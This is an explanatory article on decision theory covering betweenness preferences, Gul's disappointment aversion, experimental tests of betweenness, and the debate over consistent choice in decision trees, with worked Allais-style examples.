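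Allais's gambles have these positions, with $0 as the worst prize and $5 million as the best:

| | Probability of $0 | Probability of $5M |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Moving from gamble 1 to gamble 2, or from gamble 3 to gamble 4, adds 0.01 to the first probability and 0.10 to the second, a slope of 10. An agent prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 if its indifference lines there are steeper than 10, because gamble 2 then falls below the line through gamble 1. It prefers gamble 4 to gamble 3 if its lines there are shallower than 10. An agent with parallel lines therefore cannot make both choices, but an agent that satisfies betweenness can, provided its lines are steeper than 10 among the good lotteries on the left and shallower than 10 among the poor ones on the right.

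### One value, many utility functions

Dekel turns this picture into a formula. He assumes that there is a best and a worst outcome, and that every lottery ranked between them is exactly as good as some mixture of the two. The chance of the best outcome in that mixture, v, can serve as the lottery's value. It ranks all lotteries because a greater chance of the best outcome is always better. Dekel still needs a way to calculate v from the lottery's own outcomes and probabilities.

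Fix some v and find the indifference line through the mixture that gives the best outcome with probability v and the worst otherwise. Ignore the agent's other indifference lines and cover the triangle with parallels to this one. The parallels are the indifference lines of an imaginary expected utility maximiser. Write its utility function as u(x, v), with the v to record which line we started from, and set the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and of the best at 1. The starting mixture then has an expected utility of v × 1 + (1−v) × 0 = v. Every other lottery on the same line is equally good for the imaginary agent, so its expected utility is v as well. A lottery that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ therefore has the value v exactly when

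p₁u(x₁, v) + … + pₙu(xₙ, v) = v.

Repeating the construction for every v gives the whole *local utility function* u(x, v). With more than three outcomes, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts replace the lines, but the argument is the same.

The equation is implicit, since v appears on both sides, but it never has more than one solution. If it holds for a lottery at some v′, the lottery lies on the indifference line used to build u(x, v′), so its value is v′. For each v, the agent's preferences determine u(x, v) up to the choice of zero and unit, just as an expected utility maximiser's preferences determine u(x).

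An agent of this kind still ranks all lotteries by assigning each one a number, so its preferences are complete and transitive. But no single utility function over outcomes gives that ranking by expected utility. The agent values a gain from the worst prize to the middle one, relative to a gain from the middle one to the best, differently depending on how good the lottery is overall.

Much of expected utility theory still holds after this change. Dekel proves that the agent always prefers a lottery that offers better chances of more money if and only if u(x, v) increases with x for every v. If u(x, v) is also concave in x for every v, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the agent never prefers a version of a lottery whose prizes are spread further apart but have the same average.

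The agent's choice from any single menu of lotteries is also consistent with expected utility theory. Let v* be the value of the best lottery on the menu. All the others lie on or below its indifference line, so none of them has a higher expected utility under u(x, v*). An expected utility maximiser with that utility function could therefore have made the same choice. On another menu, the best lottery may have a different value, and explaining the agent's choice may require a different utility function.

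Gul and Lantto point out that an agent can compare two lotteries without solving the implicit equation for either of them. It only needs to find some v such that, according to u(x, v), one lottery has an expected utility of at least v and the other of at most v. The first lottery is then at least as good as the second. Such a v is hard to find only when the two lotteries are almost equally good, and then choosing the worse one makes little difference.

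### Weighted utility and disappointment aversion

Betweenness leaves the local utility function wide open, and a usable theory has to fill it in. Chew's theory of 1983, weighted utility, gives each outcome a weight w(x) as well as a utility. The value of a lottery is

v = [p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)].

If the weights are all equal, the formula gives expected utility. Dekel explains that Chew's theory needs a further axiom about how the agent's indifference sets relate to one another, while betweenness constrains only the shape of each set.

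Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, lets an outcome's weight depend on the lottery. An outcome is disappointing if its utility is no higher than the value of the lottery that produced it, and elating if it is higher. The theory adds one parameter, β, to expected utility theory, and disappointing outcomes count 1 + β times as much as elating ones. An agent is *disappointment averse* if β is positive. It maximises expected utility if β = 0, and gives elating outcomes more weight if β is between −1 and 0.

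In the implicit form, the utility of an outcome is u(x) if u(x) ≤ v, and [u(x) + βv]/(1 + β) if u(x) > v. Here v is on the same scale as u, whereas Dekel measures it by the chance of the best outcome, but the difference only relabels the indifference lines. Setting the average of these utilities equal to v, multiplying by 1 + β and collecting the terms in v gives

v = [E + (1 + β)D] / (1 + βq),

where E is the sum of probability times utility over the elating outcomes, D is the same sum over the disappointing ones, and q is the total probability of a disappointing outcome. One first has to guess which outcomes are disappointing, then check the guess against the resulting v.

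Suppose β = 1, so that disappointing outcomes count double, and the utilities are 0 for nothing, 0.87 for $1 million and 1 for $5 million.

*Gamble 1* gives $1 million for certain. Its value is the utility of that outcome, 0.870.

*Gamble 2* gives $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. If only the zero is disappointing, then E = 0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.87 = 0.8743, D = 0 and q = 0.01, so v = 0.8743/1.01 ≈ 0.866. This assumption holds because the utility of $1 million, 0.87, is higher than v. Counting the $1 million as disappointing too would give v = (0.10 + 2 × 0.7743)/1.90 ≈ 0.868, which is still below 0.87 and so contradicts that assumption.

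*Gamble 3* gives $1 million with probability 0.11. Here E = 0.11 × 0.87 = 0.0957 and q = 0.89, so v = 0.0957/1.89 ≈ 0.051.

*Gamble 4* gives $5 million with probability 0.10. Here E = 0.10 and q = 0.90, so v = 0.10/1.90 ≈ 0.053.

The agent prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3, which is Allais's pattern. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would value gamble 2 at 0.874 and choose it over gamble 1. Doubling the weight of the zero lowers the value of gamble 2 by almost 0.009, which puts it below gamble 1. In the other pair, both gambles most likely end in nothing, so the double weight roughly halves both values and does not change their order. With these utilities, every β above about 0.49 produces Allais's pattern. Chew's formula gives the same four values if the zero has a weight of 2 and the other prizes a weight of 1. The two theories differ on lotteries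 such as an even chance of $1 million or $5 million. Gul's formula doubles the weight of $1 million there because it is the disappointing result, while Chew's still gives it a weight of 1.

The agent can make both choices because the slope of its indifference lines varies. With these numbers, the slope is (0.87 + v)/0.13 for any lottery the agent ranks below $1 million for certain. The slope is about 13.4 near gamble 2, above the critical value of 10, and about 7.1 near gamble 4, below it. Among lotteries the agent prefers to $1 million for certain, the lines become shallower again.

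In the same example, an agent that keeps using one local utility function can choose against its own preferences. The function for v = 0.87 assigns 0 to nothing, 0.87 to $1 million and 0.935 to $5 million. It correctly ranks gamble 1 above gamble 2, but it gives gamble 3 an expected utility of 0.0957 and gamble 4 only 0.0935, which reverses the agent's real preference. Both figures are far below 0.87, so this v fails Gul and Lantto's test. An agent that keeps using this function chooses gambles 1 and 3, the choices Savage settled on after studying his table of tickets.

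One way to save P2 is to write disappointment into the description of the outcome. Gul's theory instead describes the outcome only as winning nothing and puts the disappointment into the valuation. Since β is the same for every lottery, the theory makes definite predictions, including that the agent will satisfy betweenness.

### A formula without the equation

The equation that defines a lottery's value has that value on both sides, so people are unlikely to choose between lotteries by solving it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An Explicit Representation for Disappointment Aversion and Other Betweenness Preferences*, found a direct formula based on *certainty equivalents*. A lottery's certainty equivalent under a utility function is the sure amount of money with the same expected utility as the lottery. A disappointment-averse agent's local utility functions generally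 give different certainty equivalents for the same lottery, and the agent ranks lotteries by the lowest of these. If β is negative, the agent uses the highest instead.

Gamble 2 illustrates the formula. The table gives its certainty equivalent under five of the agent's local utility functions, again with β = 1. It lists the utilities of these amounts on the original scale to avoid converting them into dollars.

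| Local utility function for v = | Utility of gamble 2's certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.874 |
| 0.5 | 0.869 |
| 0.866 | 0.866 |
| 0.9 | 0.869 |
| 1 | 0.874 |

The minimum is the gamble's own value, 0.866, as in the implicit calculation. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that one can at least imagine a cautious person who is unsure which utility function to apply and so uses the most pessimistic one. The same formula holds for any agent that satisfies betweenness and the other standard axioms, provided that the agent is drawn to certainty and never averse to it. More exactly, if a sure outcome is no better than a risky lottery, mixing each with the same third lottery must not make the mixture containing the sure outcome the better one.

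Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also show how much of independence an agent keeps under betweenness. The agent still ranks X at least as high as Y, whatever third lottery one mixes with both, exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility as Y under every local utility function. Mixing can change its other rankings. An agent that satisfies betweenness has either one local utility function, in which case it maximises expected utility, or infinitely many.

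The rankings that survive mixing can also be used to measure β. They identify u separately, and one more judgement then determines β. With utilities of 0 and 1 for the worst and best prizes, an agent with β = 0 values an even chance of the two at 1/2, and an agent with β = 1 values it at 1/3. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt (2007) had already proposed another way to measure the model in *Eliciting Gul’s Theory of Disappointment Aversion by the Tradeoff Method*, and thought that the earlier lack of a method might partly explain why so few people had applied the model.

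Disappointment aversion often looks like ordinary risk aversion in applications. When β is above 0, the agent's local utility functions are all at least as risk averse as u. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues apply this to an investor who divides her wealth between a safe asset and a risky one with a higher average return. If she is disappointment averse, she puts no more into the risky asset than she would as an expected utility maximiser with the same u. An observer who saw only her portfolio could take her for an expected utility maximiser with a more risk-averse utility function.

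### Laboratory tests

Allais's choices violate independence but are not evidence against betweenness. Testing betweenness requires two lotteries and a mixture of them. Suppose someone prefers $50 for certain to an even chance of $90 or $15. An experimenter can then offer them a mixture of these two options, with a 0.2 chance of $90, a 0.6 chance of $50 and a 0.2 chance of $15. If they prefer the mixture to the certain $50, perhaps because a 0.2 chance of the low prize seems too small to worry about, they rank it above both options and violate betweenness. They would also violate it by ranking the mixture below both.

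Psychologists tested betweenness before economists had built theories on the axiom. Huang and Coombs (1976), in *Tests of the betweenness property of expected utility*, treated it as a prediction of expected utility. Evans, Phillips and Holcomb (1991), in *Tests of the betweenness property in experimental financial choices*, tested it in investment decisions to learn which class of theory might fit those decisions and which variables might explain the violations.

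By 1994 there was substantial evidence against betweenness as a description of people's preferences. In *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability*, Camerer and Ho (1994) found widespread violations and ruled out intransitive preferences as the explanation, which would have put the fault in a different axiom. The violations were less systematic when participants saw the mixture as a compound lottery, in which a first draw decides which of two lotteries they play, than when they saw a single list of prizes and probabilities. The two presentations give identical chances, so people who respond to them differently violate the reduction principle. This difference matters for any use of betweenness in decision trees, because an agent there meets mixtures one draw at a time, as in the compound format.

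Camerer and Ho also fitted three theories to data from nine studies. One was Gul's. The other two keep a fixed utility function but replace the probabilities with nonlinear weights. The first transforms each probability separately, and the second transforms the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Each of the three theories adds one parameter to expected utility, and all three fitted the data much better than expected utility did. The second weighting theory is rank-dependent, and Chew and Epstein (1989) describe rank-dependent theories as the main alternative to betweenness for weakening expected utility while keeping transitivity. The better fit of Gul's theory is therefore not evidence that people satisfy betweenness, because the weighting theories, which abandon betweenness, also fitted better.

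*The Two Faces of Independence* (Burghart, Epper and Fehr, 2014) reports a later experiment that sorts people by which part of independence they violate. The paper proves that independence is equivalent to betweenness combined with *homotheticity*. Homotheticity means that mixing each of two equally good lotteries with the worst outcome in the same proportion leaves them equally good. Betweenness makes the indifference curves straight, and homotheticity makes them enlarged or reduced copies of one another, with the worst outcome's corner as the fixed point. Together, the two conditions make the curves parallel straight lines.

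A well-known variant of Allais's choices violates homotheticity. Most people in a survey by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. Gul's formula reproduces both preferences with β = 1 and utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 for $0, $3,000 and $4,000. The first two options then have values of 0.75 and 0.667, and the last two have values of 0.111 and 0.107.

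In the experiment, Burghart and colleagues asked each participant to choose lotteries from a series of straight budget lines in the probability triangle. Along each line, raising the chance of one prize meant lowering the chance of another at a fixed rate, and the rate varied from line to line. The researchers could then apply the tests that economists use to check whether a shopper's purchases fit some consistent set of preferences, without assuming a particular formula for utility. About a third of the participants made choices consistent with independence. Another third violated independence but satisfied homotheticity, so they must have violated betweenness. The rest violated both independence and homotheticity, and may or may not have violated betweenness.

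Gul's and Chew's theories are meant for people who satisfy betweenness but violate independence. Such people violate homotheticity, so in this experiment they can only have been in the last group, and they made up at most a third of the participants. The theories don't describe the third whose preferences satisfied homotheticity but violated betweenness. Burghart and colleagues complain that this group has attracted very little theoretical work. They count three papers on preferences that satisfy some form of homotheticity without betweenness, with 118 citations in total, compared with more than 800 for Gul's paper alone.

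## The dispute over choice in decision trees (1986–1990)

An agent that satisfies betweenness can make Allais's choices in a single decision, but it can run into trouble if it makes one of them in two steps. With Savage's hundred tickets, for example, the agent gets nothing if the draw yields one of tickets 12 to 100, which has probability 0.89. If the draw yields one of tickets 1 to 11, the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

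A plan to take the certain million amounts to gamble 3, a 0.11 chance of $1 million. A plan to take the risk amounts to gamble 4, a 0.10 chance of $5 million. Suppose the agent is disappointment averse, again with β = 1 and utilities of 0, 0.87 and 1 for the three prizes. The table values each option twice, first as a plan and then at the choice node, where the agent considers only what it can still win:

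| Option | As a plan, before the draw | On arrival, judged afresh |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 0.051 | 0.87 |
| 10/11 chance of $5 million | 0.053 | 0.83 |

The last figure is (10/11)/(1 + 1/11). Before the draw, the agent is most likely to end up with nothing under either plan, so one more losing ticket makes little difference. When the agent reaches the choice, only ticket 1 can still leave it with nothing, and it would rather avoid that risk. The agent changes its mind even though it has learned only that the situation it planned for has arisen. In his textbook *Decision Analysis* (1968), Howard Raiffa had already used a two-stage version of Allais's problem to argue against people with the usual preferences.

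### Paying for a change of mind

A *myopic* agent acts on its current preferences at every node and does not foresee that they will change. In this tree, it plans to take the risk but then takes the million. It has not yet paid anyone, but it has ended up with the plan it ranked second.

A dealer can turn this into a loss. Suppose the agent owns gamble 3 and accepts the dealer's offer to exchange it for gamble 4. If the draw yields one of tickets 1 to 11, the dealer offers to buy the agent's 10/11 chance of $5 million for a bit less than a million, a sum with a utility of 0.84. The agent accepts again, since the chance has a utility of only 0.83. Had it refused both offers, it would have won more on those eleven tickets and done no worse on the others.

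Economists called this "making book against oneself". Green (1987), in *“Making Book Against Oneself,” the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, described a general version in which, after some uncertainty resolves, someone offers the agent a new lottery in place of what remains. He asked which restrictions on preferences would prevent this process from leaving the agent with a plainly worse distribution of wealth than it began with. He compared these restrictions with independence and with quasi-convexity, under which a mixture is never better than the better of its parts. Quasi-convexity is half of betweenness, so the comparison raised the possibility that an argument from losses supports something weaker than independence.

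Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, opposed relaxing independence to accommodate Allais's and Ellsberg's choices. According to the *Editors' Note* that follows his article, he would rather give up completeness, because dropping independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequences of choices.

Another complaint concerned the standard method for solving decision trees. To *roll back* a tree, an agent finds the best option at each final choice node, replaces the node with that option's certainty equivalent (a sure amount that is exactly as good), and works back to the start. LaValle and Wapman (1986), in *Rolling Back Decision Trees Requires the Independence Axiom!*, argued that the method needs independence. The disappointment-averse agent shows the difficulty. Its certainty equivalent for the 10/11 chance of $5 million has a utility of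 0.833, and it values a 0.11 chance of that equivalent at 0.0485. But it values gamble 4 at 0.0526 when it considers all the chances at once. The agent therefore chooses the certain $1 million if it rolls back the tree, but the risky option if it compares whole plans.

*Does Rolling Back Decision Trees Really Require the Independence Axiom?* (1987) replies that most such analyses are proper without independence, and that the illegitimate step is turning the tree into a list of plans. On this view, 0.0485 can be the right value for the risky plan in this tree, and the agent never had a reason to prefer that plan. This view gives up the reduction principle, since the agent must value a two-stage lottery differently from a one-stage lottery with the same final chances.

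### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond turned the complaint into a theorem. The original is in Hammond (1988), *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, and Gul and Lantto give a version with a very short proof. It uses two assumptions:

- *Consistency with a preference order*: the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, and in every tree it is willing to follow exactly those plans whose lotteries are best in that ranking.
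- *Consequentialism*: what the agent is willing to choose at a node depends only on what can still happen from that node, and not on the rest of the tree.

Consequentialism in this sense is a condition on choice in decision trees. The moral theory of the same name concerns what makes actions right.

Any lotteries X, Y and Z and any probability p between 0 and 1 define two decision trees. In the first, the agent chooses between X and Y. The second starts with a chance node that leads to a choice between X and Y with probability p, and otherwise to Z. In the second tree, planning to choose X yields the mixture pX + (1−p)Z, and planning to choose Y yields pY + (1−p)Z.

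Suppose X ≽ Y. By consistency, the agent is willing to choose X in the first tree. The choice node in the second tree offers the same two lotteries, so by consequentialism the agent is willing to choose X there too. By consistency again, the plan to choose X must be at least as good as the plan to choose Y, so

pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z.

The converse also holds. If the first mixture is at least as good as the second, the agent is willing to choose X in the second tree and therefore also in the first, so X ≽ Y. Together, the two directions give the independence axiom. If the agent's ranking is also continuous, then by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem the agent maximises expected utility.

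In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) explains that he wanted to derive the preference order as well, because many ethicists doubt that one exists. He divides the assumptions differently. His theory must cover every finite tree, including purely hypothetical ones. Behaviour at a node must be the same whether we treat the node as part of a larger tree or as the start of its own, which is what Gul and Lantto call consequentialism. If two trees make the same lotteries available, the agent must be willing to end up with the same ones in both. Hammond reserves the word "consequentialism" for this last requirement.

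An agent can face lotteries X, Y and Z in a single choice, or in a tree where it first either takes Z or goes on to choose between X and Y. Both make the same three lotteries available, so if the agent is willing to choose X in the single choice, it must be willing to go on and choose X in the tree. It is therefore willing to choose X when only X and Y are on offer. If it is also willing to choose Y at the tree's second node, it must be willing to choose Y from all three. These properties, extended to menus of any finite size, guarantee a complete and transitive ranking.

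Hammond's three assumptions still allow preferences that no utility function represents. Someone might care first about raising the probability of the best outcome and consider the probability of the second-best only to break ties. These preferences satisfy independence but not continuity, so Hammond adds a continuity assumption to derive expected utility.

Every step of the two-tree proof is valid, so a critic has to reject an assumption. The myopic agent accepts consequentialism but does not carry out the plan it ranked highest. Its losses are a reason to avoid that combination, but they do not show which of the two assumptions to give up.

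### Machina's reply

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave up consequentialism. He argued that it applies over time the same separability that non-expected utility agents reject. In the two-tree proof, consequentialism makes Z irrelevant to the choice between X and Y. Anyone who accepts Allais's choices already holds that the shared part of two gambles can affect their ranking, so the proof gives them no new reason to change their mind.

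Machina argues that an agent at a choice node should take account of the risks it bore on the way there. He compares these past risks to something the agent has consumed, which can still affect what it wants next. Someone who had fish for lunch may want something else for dinner without being inconsistent.

In the worked tree, Machina's agent still counts the 0.89 chance of getting nothing that it has just avoided when it reaches the choice node. The overall value of the risky plan is 0.0526, and the agent's local utility function for that value assigns 0 to nothing, 0.461 to $1 million and 0.526 to $5 million. A 10/11 chance of $5 million is then worth 0.478, which is more than 0.461, so the agent willingly takes the risk, as it planned. The dealer can sell it gamble 4 but cannot buy the gamble back at a discount.

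In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to handing it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother should toss again, since she still prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. She answers that he has had his chance. Most people will side with the mother, though her answer depends on the fact that Benjamin could have won, which is no longer possible. Gul and Lantto reply that such cases turn on fairness and an indivisible prize, and may have less to do with rational choice under uncertainty. They have a point, because the mother could distinguish "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" from "Abigail gets the treat because I picked her". If outcomes are described this way, an expected utility maximiser can behave just as she does.

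Hammond makes the same move more generally, saying that many critics have failed to see how far the idea of a consequence can be extended. If a risk the agent has borne matters to it, the risk belongs in the description of what the agent gets. The choice nodes in the two trees then lead to different consequences, and the theorem no longer requires the same choice at both. Like Savage, Hammond admits that unlimited redescription leads to tautology. He thinks consequentialism has content once the consequences are fixed, and he would rather argue about which ones to include. But broadening the idea of a consequence also weakens the theorem as an argument against Machina, because someone who counts borne risks as consequences can make Allais's choices and still satisfy Hammond's assumptions. To exclude those choices, Hammond needs a separate argument that borne risks don't matter.

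Hammond later tried a different starting point in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), which defines a regrettable consequence as one that comes from a mistake the agent should have been able to foresee, rather than from bad luck. Savage's car buyer makes such a mistake if he orders the radio. Hammond proves that an agent's judgements can explain its behaviour in every finite tree as the avoidance of such consequences if and only if the judgements are complete and transitive, satisfy independence, and obey a version of the sure-thing principle. The idea that rational agents avoid foreseeable regret is attractive, but the framework starts from a single ranking of consequences for each event. This means that what counts as regrettable once an event has occurred cannot depend on what the agent could have received had the event not occurred, although Machina's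 agent would say that it does.

A more practical difficulty for Machina is that his agent has to remember past risks. On his account, two agents with the same tastes and prospects can choose differently because one of them ran a large risk an hour ago. Everyone has survived a great many risks, and an agent that had to recall them all before choosing could hardly choose at all. Machina's agent can be consistent only if something settles where the relevant tree begins, and so which past risks count. An expected utility maximiser doesn't need such a starting point, because risks it has already borne cancel out of every comparison.

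Gul and Lantto found Machina's argument compelling but thought it left room for a weaker form of consequentialism that applies when the risk has not changed what the agent can get.

### Resolute and sophisticated choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a similar way of acting in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A *resolute* agent picks the plan it judges best at the start and then carries it out, and its later preferences depend on that plan. In the worked tree, it takes the risk, as Machina's agent does, and the dealer makes no money from it. Machina explains this choice by saying that the risk already borne affects how much the agent values what is left, whereas McClennen says that having adopted the plan gives the agent a reason to keep to it.

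Suppose the resolute agent then draws ticket 1. It gets nothing, having turned down a certain million that it would have taken in a fresh choice. Hammond holds that it had no reason to follow the plan when it turned down the million, unless keeping a resolution is itself a consequence that matters. On his view, an agent at a node faces only the part of the tree that remains, so an earlier recommendation that differs from the present one gives it no reason to act. McClennen's defenders can reply that an agent with this attitude will foreseeably do worse by the ranking it had at the start. Both sides are right about the tree, since the agent ranks the risky plan higher at the start but would rank the million higher in a fresh choice at the later node.

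Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that losses from trading are not neutral ground in this dispute. She contends that the usual argument from sure losses fails to establish separability if an agent's choices are judged by its preferences among uncertain prospects. She thinks the argument draws its appeal from more basic desires, such as wanting more money. If choices are judged by those desires, separability is required only of agents that also want their dispositions to choose to remain stable over time and across situations. Other agents might avoid the losses another way, for instance by being resolute in the few cases where a dealer could exploit them.

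A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will choose at each later node and considers only plans that it will carry out. It expects to change its mind and does not bind itself by a resolution. The economist Robert Strotz proposed this approach in 1956 for people whose tastes change over time. In the worked tree, the sophisticated agent knows it will take the million, so reaching the choice node is worth no more to it than gamble 3. When the dealer offers to exchange gamble 3 for gamble 4, the agent declines because it foresees that it would later sell the gamble back at a discount.

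The sophisticated agent avoids the dealer but will pay someone else to limit its choices. Suppose a lawyer can bind it to take the risk, much as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. The fee is a 3% chance of forfeiting the $5 million if it wins, which lowers its chance of the large prize from 0.10 to 0.097. That chance is worth 0.0510, while gamble 3, which the agent expects to end up with otherwise, is worth 0.0506, so it hires the lawyer. Yet it would have done at least as well on every ticket if it had taken the risk without the lawyer, whom the resolute agent doesn't need.

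Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, gives an example in which the agent becomes more willing to gamble once it reaches the later choice. Tickets 12 to 100 now pay $1 million instead of nothing. At the start, the agent can settle for $900,000 on tickets 1 to 11, or keep open the choice between $1 million for certain and the 10/11 chance of $5 million. It would most like to keep the choice open and then take the $1 million, since this guarantees $1 million on every ticket. But its preferences follow rank-dependent utility, and it foresees that it will gamble if it gets the chance, so it settles for the $900,000. It therefore gets $100,000 less on tickets 1 to 11 than under its favourite plan, and the same amount on the rest.

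A sophisticated agent may turn down free information. Suppose the disappointment-averse agent can choose between gambles 3 and 4 now, or wait until it learns whether one of tickets 1 to 11 was drawn. If it waits, it will take the million if one of those tickets was drawn, which amounts to choosing gamble 3. It prefers gamble 4, so it chooses now. An expected utility maximiser never does worse by waiting for free information.

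Critics have treated the refusal of free information as a paradox. Siniscalchi answers that it looks odd only if we forget that waiting also changes which plans the agent will carry out. He shows how to recognise sophistication from an agent's initial preferences among whole trees, without dividing the agent, as Strotz's approach suggested, into several selves that play a game against one another. In the worked tree, the sophisticated agent would most like to have only the risky option. It values having both options the same as having only the certain million, because it knows it won't use the risky option if it has both. This makes the behaviour understandable, but the agent that hires the lawyer still chooses a dominated plan.

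### Judging every stage by the same model

An agent may not need to give up one of the assumptions in every tree. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, list three that together lead to expected utility if an agent follows them in all trees. The first is that the agent carries out its plans. The second is consequentialism. The third, which they call *invariance*, is that the order in which uncertainties resolve does not affect how the agent values a plan. They ask what is possible if the agent keeps the first two in a given tree but may care about that order.

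In their example, a firm decides whether to make a product, learns whether the unit cost is high or low, and then decides how to market it without knowing the size of the market. If the firm carries out its plans and satisfies consequentialism in this tree, it can roll the tree back. Sarin and Wakker add a condition called *sequential consistency*. A firm that has adopted a family of theories, such as rank-dependent utility, should use that family at each stage of rolling back, and the resulting ranking of whole plans should belong to the family too. The weights or utilities may differ from one stage to another. They found that this leaves very different amounts of freedom to different families:

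| Family | Where it can depart from expected utility |
|---|---|
| Betweenness | First stage only |
| Rank-dependent utility | Last stage only |
| Weighted utility | Nowhere |
| Multiple priors | Every stage |

Rolling back a decision tree requires the agent to rank the options on one branch the same way regardless of what it would get on another. Under betweenness, an agent behaves like a different expected utility maximiser at each level of overall value. A better prize on one branch raises that level for the whole plan, so the ranking on the other branch stays fixed only if all these maximisers rank its options the same way. They must therefore share the same utility function and the same probabilities for events after the first stage. Only the probabilities of first-stage events can still vary with the overall value.

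Weighted utility instead keeps the probabilities fixed and varies the utilities, so it reduces to expected utility. Gul's theory of disappointment aversion has the same structure and appears to face the same problem, although Sarin and Wakker left it for later work.

Under rank-dependent utility, the weights on outcomes generally change when a prize on one branch rises above a prize on another. Rolling back doesn't allow this, so the agent must use ordinary probabilities for the branches. It can still weight outcomes by rank within each branch. In one of Sarin and Wakker's examples, high and low cost are equally likely, and for each cost the agent gives the better result a weight of 0.4 and the worse a weight of 0.6. If utility equals money, a branch with results of $100 and $0 is worth $40 to this agent, and a branch that pays $50 for certain is worth $50. The whole plan is worth the average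 of the two, $45.

In the multiple-priors theory, an agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. Sarin and Wakker show that the theory can depart from expected utility at every stage, and conclude that this removes the argument that such theories cannot handle choice over time. Their result requires the set to contain every combination of a first-stage probability with second-stage probabilities drawn from the set.

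Ellsberg's bettor does not have such a set. Suppose she considers every possible mix of the 60 black and yellow balls, and will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow. Beforehand she prefers to bet on "black or yellow", with a lowest chance of 2/3, over "red or yellow", with a lowest chance of 1/3. If she learns that the ball is not yellow, the choice is between black and red. Updating each distribution in her set gives red a lowest chance of 1/3 and black a lowest chance of 0, so she switches. Siniscalchi uses this reversal as his main example. Adding the missing combinations to her set would prevent the reversal, but the larger set would include distributions on which red has a chance of only 1/9, although she knows that the chance is 1/3. With the larger set she could roll back this tree, but she would no longer make Ellsberg's choices. She would prefer "red or yellow" from the start,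 because its lowest chance would still be 1/3 while that of "black or yellow" would fall to 0.

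## Dynamic programming solvability: Gul and Lantto's theorem (1990)

Hammond derived independence from two assumptions, and Machina avoided that conclusion by rejecting one of them, consequentialism. The other assumption is that an agent carries out plans that are best in some ranking of lotteries. This alone does not restrict the ranking, because an agent with any preferences can choose its favourite of the lotteries available in a decision tree and follow a plan that produces it. Gul and Lantto therefore looked for a weaker requirement than consequentialism that is still reasonable to impose on behaviour in trees. They proposed three conditions and proved that each is equivalent to betweenness.

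### The trees and the agent

Gul and Lantto use decision trees with two stages. The agent makes an initial choice, and chance then leads either to a prize or to one of several final choice nodes. At a final node, the agent picks a lottery over sums of money between a worst sum and a best one. The approach extends directly to trees with more stages.

Multiplying out the probabilities turns each plan into a single lottery, so the setting assumes the reduction principle. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that cares whether its risks come in one step or two. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* notes that Machina and others who wrote on consistency in decision trees made the same assumption.

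Gul and Lantto keep the consistency assumption from Hammond's theorem, so the plans the agent is willing to follow in any tree (its *optimal* plans) are exactly those whose lotteries it ranks highest. They also require the ranking to be continuous and *monotone* (the agent always prefers better chances of more money).

### Weak consequentialism

Machina argued that a risk the agent has borne can affect what it wants next. Gul and Lantto accept this when the risk has changed what the agent can get. But suppose the agent reaches a node where its favourite lottery is still available, and every other lottery on offer was also available at the start. It has no reason to be disappointed, because it can still have its favourite, or elated, because it has gained no new options. *Weak consequentialism* requires the favourite to remain acceptable at such a node. More exactly, if an optimal plan might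 lead there, changing the plan's choice at that node to the favourite gives another optimal plan.

The condition does not apply to the tree in which tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing and tickets 1 to 11 lead to a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At the start, the agent can get only a 0.11 chance of $1 million or a 0.10 chance of $5 million. Getting $1 million for certain becomes possible only at the later node, so weak consequentialism permits the agent to take the risk there, as Machina's agent does.

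The mother with one treat and two children violates the condition. Tossing a coin was her best option at the start, but once Abigail has won, the mother refuses to toss again, even though she still could.

### Dynamic programming solvability

*Dynamic programming* solves a large problem by solving its parts separately and combining the solutions. Rolling back a decision tree is one example, and it works only if the agent can decide what to do at one final node without first deciding what it would do at the others.

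*Dynamic programming solvability* holds if, whenever two plans with the same initial choice are both optimal, so is every plan that takes its choice at each final node from one or the other. Gul and Lantto illustrate the condition with a commuter who can walk, drive, cycle or take the bus. If the commuter finds it optimal to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, and also optimal to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny, the condition requires two more plans to be optimal. One is to drive if it rains and walk if it is sunny, and the other is to take the bus if it rains and cycle if it is sunny.

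The mother violates this condition as well. She finds it optimal to give Abigail the treat on heads and Benjamin the treat on tails, and equally optimal to do the reverse. Combining the heads part of the first plan with the tails part of the second gives Abigail the treat whatever happens, which the mother likes less, so she cannot decide what to do on heads until she has decided what to do on tails.

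### Expected utility that varies with the choice set

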